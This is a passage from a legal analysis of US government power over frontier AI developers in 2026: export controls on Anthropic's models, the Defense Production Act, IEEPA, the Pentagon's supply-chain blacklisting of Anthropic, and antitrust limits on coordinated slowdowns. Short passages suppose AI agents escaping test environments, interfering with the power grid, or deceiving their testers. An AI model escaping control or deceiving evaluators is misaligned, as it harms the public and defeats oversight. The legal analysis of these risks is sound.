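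Anthropic complied with the letter and did not challenge it in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Part of its development team works in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Challengers have few other arguments, because the act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

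Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). So the court never decided whether letting someone use a model is an export, and the department can make the same claim again. Other cases could easily end the same way, because the department can lift a control within weeks, before a judge rules, and the affected developer has strong reasons to negotiate rather than sue.

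### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one. Its argument, with the support that others have given it, runs as follows:

1. When Anthropic did not withdraw a model at officials' request, they used a binding power to force it off the market.
2. The government can do this again to any developer, without published criteria.
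3. Developers know this, so they do what officials ask before a release, even though the June order calls its process voluntary.
4. A developer that cannot safely release a model without the government's agreement needs a licence in practice.

There is good evidence that developers know about the threat. According to S&P Global, Kessler testified that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that stay outside the June order's process, and that companies now knew this. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

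The argument is weaker when extended from Anthropic to other developers. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and officials acted because the company would not withdraw the model afterwards. The June letter therefore shows more clearly that the government can recall a model than that developers must get approval first. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later at the government's request fits the argument, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with officials or shared their concern. An informal licence that covers only a few very capable models also does not apply to most of the industry.

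Courts have had to distinguish persuasion from coercion in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit one distributor to ask what he had done about the books. The commission could not ban a book or punish anybody, but the Supreme Court found it was running a system of censorship, because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution.

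In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A court must ask whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court treated four factors as useful guides: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

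The 90-minute demand to Anthropic looks coercive by these guides. Officials set a deadline, had at least arguable power over the company, and used it the same day. Bessent reportedly told Amodei that he was making a "bad decision". It is less clear whether the request to OpenAI was coercive. No threat is on the public record, but officials had just shown with Anthropic what they could do, and *Bantam Books* suggests that courts consider that background as well as the words of a request. The same case weakens the White House's point that it has no formal power to permit or refuse a release, since the commission had no formal power over books either. Kessler's remark about tools comes closest to stating a consequence for developers that stay out of the voluntary process.

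But coercion in this sense is not always unlawful. Both cases were about officials who tried to suppress speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. An official may say "fix this or I will enforce the law" if the law gives him that power and he is not using it to punish a view. Under the two cases, a court could find that a developer had no real choice and still uphold the government's action. Whether the pressure was lawful would then depend largely on whether access to the model is an export.

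The administration replies that the controls were a last resort against one company that would not address a specific danger. Officials said no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why they singled out Anthropic. They lifted the controls after 18 days, and the June order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

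This is a reasonable defence of a single emergency action. It is less convincing about what followed, because Anthropic's promises cover future models and Lutnick can restore the controls if he decides the company has broken its commitments. Anthropic's participation in pre-release review is therefore no longer voluntary in any ordinary sense. No other developer is publicly known to have made such a bargain, but is-informed letters are private, so outsiders might not learn of one.

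## Emergency powers and government purchasing

Export controls apply to a model only when someone exports it, so a president who wants to influence what a developer does inside its own data centres needs a different power. Officials have turned to two older statutes, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and to the government's position as a large customer.

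| Power | What officials must establish | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The order promotes the national defence | Serving the government before other customers | A company can refuse an order for something it does not supply |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The information helps to administer the Act, which includes studying industry | Reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony | It does not change how a company trains or releases a model |
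| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | A halt to dealings in property with a foreign interest, and reports on them | Purely domestic dealings are out of reach |
| Contract terms | The terms help the government buy economically and efficiently | Only what the seller agrees to | A company can decline to sell |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The product poses a significant risk to government systems | Removal from those systems and from contractors' work on them | The company can still sell to everyone else |

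### Priority orders

The president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency. He has to find that an order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which the Act defines to include energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President give a government order priority, so that a company must accept it and fill it before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who can use them and for what.

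Suppose a cloud company has rented 50,000 AI chips to a developer and the Pentagon needs 10,000 of them for a month. With a priority order, the Pentagon gets its chips first and the developer's work slows down. The developer cannot recover damages from the cloud company for the delay, because section 707 protects companies that break a contract to comply with an order. A company that wilfully refuses a priority order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

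Commerce Department rules allow a supplier to reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. The president cannot use Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

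In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. His complaint is mainly about money, but a wider definition also expands the president's power to give orders.

### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from any person, by regulation, subpoena or other means, to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and the Commerce Department has long used it to require defence suppliers to answer surveys.

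The reporting requirement in Joe Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, relied on this power. It covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold that the FRONTIER Act would use. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report how they protected the training process and the model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

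The department ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify the department if it had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it had acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with very fast internal connections.
2. The department would send the company questions about its training, security and safety tests.
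3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at a third of that speed the run would take about five weeks. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster rule which companies could do a reportable run, including those that had not yet planned one. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

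Critics argued that Congress wrote section 705 to let the government learn what industry can produce, not to let it supervise the safety of a commercial product. They also objected to imposing a permanent quarterly reporting duty under a power that officials had mostly used for occasional surveys. Some thought that forcing a company to report on its model's dangers raised a free speech problem.

The department replied that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were safe and reliable. That reasoning supports questions about security and reliability well, since a stolen or erratic model would serve the military poorly. It is weaker support for asking whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen, which has little to do with supplying the military, although officials could cite the homeland security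 part of the definition. Of the duties a president might place on developers under existing law, reporting has the best textual support.

No court ruled on the question, and the department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. On 2 September 2026, Trump signed H.R. 6500 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), which moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (bill text, GovInfo).

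Title I and section 705 are therefore in force at the start of December but will lapse within days unless Congress acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, including section 707's protection from damages and section 708's power to sponsor agreements among competitors.

After the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new priority contracts, but could arguably place new orders under those they had already awarded. In another lapse, a president who had no such contract with a developer would have to wait for Congress to renew the act before issuing one.

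Congress may well pass another short extension of the DPA. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes one likely outcome as a temporary funding bill that lasts into January or March and also extends other expiring laws. The House Financial Services Committee has approved a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, by 41 votes to none in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a wider definition of national defence that emphasises public health. A reporting system for frontier models would need years of stable authority, but the DPA, on which it would currently rest, expires within days.

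### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA has stricter conditions for use. The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then block or regulate a wide range of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and can demand full reports on those dealings. Congress can end the emergency by a joint resolution, but the president can veto it.

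The main plan to use IEEPA for AI concerned cloud computing. A foreign group that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them from an American provider under a false name. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make providers verify who their foreign customers were. His order relied on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Biden's AI order added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who were training powerful models.

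In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and to work out whether the customer was foreign. Providers would have had 15 days to report any deal with a foreign customer that could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department could also have banned a provider from serving particular foreign customers. It had not finished this rule either when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order but not his own 2021 order, so most of the plan still has a basis.

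The government would have learned very little from the rule about the leading American developers, since they are not foreign customers. The rule is a fairly good example of the limits of IEEPA. Officials can use the act to ask an American company about its foreign dealings, and sometimes to forbid them, but they cannot use it where there is no foreign link.

The Supreme Court ruled against tariffs in *Learning Resources* but left intact the president's explicit power under IEEPA to block or prohibit foreign transactions. The cloud rule would probably survive on that reasoning, because it mostly requires information about foreign dealings. To regulate the training of American models under IEEPA, the president would have to read a new power into the statute's general verbs. The Court refused to do that for tariffs, even though imports plainly have a foreign link.

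### Contract terms and supply-chain designations

The government can require safety tests, incident reports or an outside audit as a condition of buying from a developer. This does not require an emergency, and a developer that signs the contract is legally bound by its terms. If every agency used the same terms, they would work much like an industry standard for the companies that sell to the government.

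But the president's general authority over purchasing comes from a 1949 statute about economical and efficient buying, and courts have enforced that limit. In 2021 Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several federal appeals courts kept the requirement blocked in much of the country. Requiring a model to pass safety tests is much more closely related to what the government is buying than the vaccine rule was, but a condition that a company slow down all its training, including for models the government will never use, would look more like that rule.

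Two statutes also let officials exclude a supplier they consider a risk. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. This difference in wording was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

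### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. In The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the department insisted that September on being allowed to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that work without human control.

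On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until the 27th to drop both limits. Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract if Amodei refused, and also to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

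Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so its legality is untested and would have depended largely on what he ordered. If he had demanded the existing model without the two contract terms, he could have argued that Anthropic already supplied that product, and Anthropic would have replied that the limits were among its usual terms of sale. If he had demanded a model retrained to do what Claude refuses to do, Anthropic would have had the stronger argument, because it supplied no such model to anyone.

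Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was too urgent to wait. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on department work. Hegseth had relied on both statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

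The Pentagon mainly argued that a private supplier should not be able to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. Anthropic answered that it left operational decisions to the military and had ruled out only two broad areas of use, one of them because today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons. Anthropic said the designation was punishment for stating this position publicly.

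Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She reasoned that a supplier that openly enforces its contract is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the department had retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism rather than responding to a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports.

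On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but said the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act, like section 3252, required malicious intent.

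The two rulings are compatible, since the majority in Washington said it did not disagree with the California decision, which concerned a differently worded law. In practice the Pentagon got most of what it wanted. It told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The designation does not bar the rest of the government from using them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers practically every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In the latest reported step, on 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic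 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Anthropic is right to worry about how broad the ruling is. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so every one of them "manipulates" its product in the majority's sense. Officials would still have to find a significant risk and explain why no milder measure would work, but the court asked only whether such findings were reasonable. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the $200 million it stood to earn from the Pentagon. A government could use that much leverage to get developers to test their models, but in this case it was used to penalize a company for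 keeping a safeguard.

### Could the president order a halt to training?

Suppose AI agents from several companies begin interfering with the power grid, and the president orders every frontier developer to suspend its largest training run for 60 days.

The best argument for the president's lawyers would rest on the power to allocate facilities under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defence under the Act, and Commerce Department rules already provide for a "directive" that tells a company to stop or reduce production, or to divert its facilities to another purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set a loose precedent in April 2020, when it used the allocation power to stop exporters from shipping scarce masks and gloves abroad without its approval. If the argument succeeded, the president would be acting with Congress's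 authority, in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

The developers would reply that Congress gave the president the power to allocate so that the country could get things it needed for defence. The 2020 export ban kept more masks in American hospitals when they were scarce, but suspending a training run would not supply anyone with anything. The department's rules reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve. Congress also let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, and has not passed the bills that would let officials shut a model down. After the tariff ruling, at least three justices would want clearer wording from Congress before they let a president halt an industry's main activity.

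The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) offers a weaker route. It lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest, in response to a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Foreign funds have invested in several developers, and in 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. But a shareholder does not own a company's computers, and the danger in this example comes from American models. Purchasing powers would let the president threaten each company with the loss of government business. That might persuade most of them to stop, but he could not order any of them to do so.

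If the president ordered developers to stop training on the grounds that it is dangerous, the developers would have the better argument. The president would have a fair chance of defending a narrower order. For example, if defenders of the electric grid were short of computing power, the president could require developers to turn over specified chips to them for 60 days, which would delay any training on those chips. A developer with enough other chips could keep training.

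## Letting competitors agree: antitrust law and government-sponsored agreements

A president probably cannot order every developer to stop training, so a coordinated slowdown would need the developers' consent. But section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that breaks it can face prosecution as well as lawsuits from its customers.

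### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 covers only agreements, so it applies if Anthropic and OpenAI agree that each will delay a model for six months, but not if Anthropic decides to do so by itself. The companies need not sign anything, because a court can infer an agreement from emails, meetings and behaviour that would make little sense for a company acting alone.

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se", because they almost always do harm. Examples are agreements among rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and they cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits.

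Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Safety arguments are hard to fit into these steps. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. A developer that defended a slowdown by saying the AI race is dangerous would be making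 much the same argument.

A company convicted under section 1 can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for plain cartels, so companies that join a safety agreement face a larger risk from private lawsuits, in which courts triple the damages. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that a six-month slowdown made those subscriptions worth 10 per cent less. Each customer would have lost $12, for a total of $240 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $720 million. A court could make any one of them pay the whole sum.

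### A shared flaw, a common test and a pause

If a developer discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used test environment, it can tell its rivals how without revealing its prices or plans, and each rival remains free to decide how to respond. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies that properly shared technical information about cyber threats would face little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning can extend to weaknesses in models, malicious uses and incident reports. The developer would create antitrust risk if it added to its warning that it will hold back its next model until March, because its rivals would then know that they can take their time too.

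If five developers adopted the same test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and each published its score, a court would very probably apply the rule of reason. The companies would have a good defence, because a common test helps customers compare products. The agreement would be harder to defend if the five also promised not to release any model that fails, because they would then be deciding together what customers may buy.

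Companies can also use a safety test to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel makers immunity from antitrust claims. Developers of closed models who wrote a test that no open model could pass would face similar suspicion.

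An agreement by all five to stop training new models for six months is much riskier. Plaintiffs would argue that it limits output and is therefore illegal per se, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that they could also call it an agreement to slow innovation. The Justice Department made a similar claim in 1969, when it sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to hold back devices that cut exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it. Their alleged delay harmed public health, whereas developers would be pausing to protect the public, but the engineers' case makes that difference hard to use as a defence.

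The developers could argue instead that customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and that a pause would let the industry sell products that people can trust. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court required a fuller inquiry into dentists' limits on advertising because patients have similar trouble judging dental services. That precedent might keep a court from condemning a pause automatically. The developers would still have to explain why each could not do more testing alone, or why a common test would not be enough.

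Encouragement from the White House would not make the pause lawful. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of their buying programme and approved it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides such a procedure today.

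### How a section 708 agreement works

The government has to start the process, and officials take part throughout. Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The president finds that there may be a direct threat to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. He can then consult companies about an agreement, or delegate the job to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days beforehand and get the attorney general's approval.
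2. The official issues rules on how companies may develop and carry out agreements. The attorney general must approve the rules after consulting the FTC's chairman, and the public can normally comment on them.
3. The official announces each drafting meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, and chairs it. The attorney general and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. Outsiders may attend too, unless the subject is one that the law allows officials to discuss in private, such as classified information. Someone must keep a full transcript.
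4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The attorney general finds in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition, and no approach without an agreement, could reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement can take effect once this finding is in the Federal Register.
6. A federal employee attends every meeting at which the companies carry out the agreement. The companies keep records that the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect.
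7. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew their findings. The attorney general or the sponsoring official can change or end it at any time, and the companies lose protection for anything they do afterwards.

In return, the companies gain a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and similar state laws. A customer can still sue, and the company must then prove that it followed the rules and acted within the agreement. The defence fails if officials did not actively supervise the agreement, or if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to break antitrust law. Companies also get a defence if they break other contracts in an emergency because of the agreement, which could matter to a developer that had promised a customer a new model by a certain date.

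### Medical supplies and nuclear fuel

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the pandemic to let competing manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of protective equipment, medicines and other medical goods. It held a public meeting on the proposal on 21 May 2020, and the agreement took effect 88 days later, on 17 August. The companies then needed separate plans of action, detailed schemes for carrying out the agreement, and the plan for protective equipment came only in December. The process was too slow to help with the spring shortages, but the agreement was in place for later ones.

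The administration used section 708 for munitions in 2026, but its nuclear fuel arrangement shows more clearly how an agreement can expand. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek agreements with domestic nuclear companies, and the department set up a consortium that year. It then revised the arrangement, and the new version needed its own antitrust review. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) describes three plans of action. The first covers the supply of material, from mining to enrichment, the second covers making, using and recycling fuel, and the third covers workers, supply chains and finance. The Justice Department made its finding on 17 April 2026 and published it six days later.

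The notice is about two pages long and repeats the statutory test without explaining why a less restrictive arrangement would fail. An attorney general who favours an agreement therefore need not write a long justification. But officials could easily argue that both arrangements helped national defence, because each was meant to increase the supply of something the country lacked. An agreement to slow AI development would invite much closer scrutiny.

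### Could an agreement on pace qualify?

A president could probably make the necessary finding, since the Act requires only that conditions "may" pose a threat to national defence. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and Amodei warns in his essay of agents that could take over the internet. But only the president can begin the process, and Trump has called such fears a hoax.

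A section 708 agreement does not have to increase production. Until 2009, the statute tied these agreements to preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress removed those words that year, and an agreement now has only to "help provide for the national defense". An agreement on pace therefore fits section 708 better than a compulsory halt fits the power to allocate facilities. Opponents could reply that the section's heading still mentions expanding production. They might also cite the Supreme Court's tariff ruling against finding large new powers in old statutes, although section 708 offers willing companies a defence and doesn't compel anyone to act.

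The attorney general's finding would be harder to justify. He would have to conclude that outside evaluators, common tests and each company's own pauses could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. A general limit on how fast AI may improve would probably not meet that standard, because it restricts far more than the danger requires. A six-month agreement not to let AI systems design and train their successors without a person approving each run would be easier to justify, because the companies could still compete on price, products and ordinary research. The case would be considerably stronger if such a system had recently escaped control.

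Officials would also have to supervise the agreement actively, which means checking each company's training plans and use of chips. CAISI is small, so the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company could supply much of the information. They should report it to officials and not to the other companies, or rivals could use the agreement as an excuse to study each other's strategies.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in the companies' conversations. But Section 708 would require a federal official at every meeting. It also would not cover anything the companies had agreed before the government started the process, or protect them from competition law in Europe.

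Even a lawful agreement would leave the companies' incentives largely unchanged. A developer could refuse to join or could leave, and section 708 contains no penalty for either.

### Quicker routes with less protection

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The main routes to such work differ in how long they take and whom they bind.

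| Route | Speed | What the companies gain | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 agreement | About three months in 2020, before any plan of action | A defence in federal and state antitrust cases | They must prove the defence in court |
| Business review letter | Usually months, but days in an emergency | The Justice Department's current intention to sue or not | States and customers can sue |
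| FTC advisory opinion | Usually months | The commission's view, which it can withdraw | States and customers can sue |
| Research-venture notice | A filing within 90 days of the agreement, with no approval needed | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Anyone can still sue |
| Cyber information-sharing law | At once, while the law is in force | An exemption for sharing threats and defences | Anything outside that sharing |

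Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and receive a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge the plan. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and on 4 April the department cleared five medical distributors to work together on supplies. It could presumably move as fast after an AI incident. A letter doesn't bind a court, though according to Mondaq judges may find agency guidance persuasive.

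The research-venture notice comes from a 1984 statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Developers that set up a joint laboratory to study how models deceive their testers could notify the two agencies and limit any damages to the actual loss. In the subscription example, that would reduce damages from $720 million to $240 million. But the statute generally does not cover an agreement that restricts members' other research, so it would protect the laboratory but not an agreement to pause training. Holland & Knight also calls the protection partial.

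The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the only one of these routes that removes antitrust liability altogether, but it applies just to companies exchanging signs of a cyberattack and ways to stop it. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or sharing plans for future competition. The act lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it the next month, so companies have to check that it is in force.

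It is unclear whether the cyber law covers every AI danger. A method for making a model hack a bank looks like a cyber threat, but a method for making it explain how to grow a pathogen may not count as one. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Bloomberg's source said that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The exemption would settle most doubts about whether developers can share warnings, but not whether they can agree to slow down.

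### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in the federal court for Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also cite the July letter from developers' employees as a sign that the coordination began earlier. The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

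Plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough alone. Chief executives who agree in public that the industry should slow down have not necessarily agreed on how much, or when. Amodei's request for government permission also suggests he did not think the companies had a deal yet. The July letter is weak evidence of an agreement too, because it asked for government help, and antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act.

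But rivals can also reach an agreement in public, and a plaintiff who gets past this stage can demand the companies' internal messages. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If those discussions touched on release dates, the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger. They would still have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult for models that nobody has released.

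SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and send its part to arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). In the latest reported step, on 16 November, the judge refused to let the company separate from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

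The Accord's standards meetings could attract a similar suit, since they would regularly bring six large companies together. The dates that the six accepted in December are fairly safe, because hiring an auditor by New Year doesn't limit what anyone sells. The risk would rise if they agreed on a score that every model must reach before release, or if they set standards that smaller companies could not afford. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. If the six required arrangements on that scale across the industry, a small developer would need about $200 million a year to comply. Trump's signature on the Accord would not protect the six, for the same reason that officials' approval did not protect the oil companies. Ordinary precautions would help more, such as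 a fixed agenda, minutes and an antitrust lawyer in the room.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. Without new legislation, the Justice Department can promise not to sue, and officials can sponsor a section 708 agreement.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation can keep out new competitors while an exemption lets the existing ones cooperate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that this was his personal opinion and that he said Trump would set the policy. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks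 Upstream* (2026), he had pointed to near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition. An agreement to space out releases would slow that pace. Ferguson could not veto a section 708 agreement, however, because the attorney general must consult him but does not need his consent.

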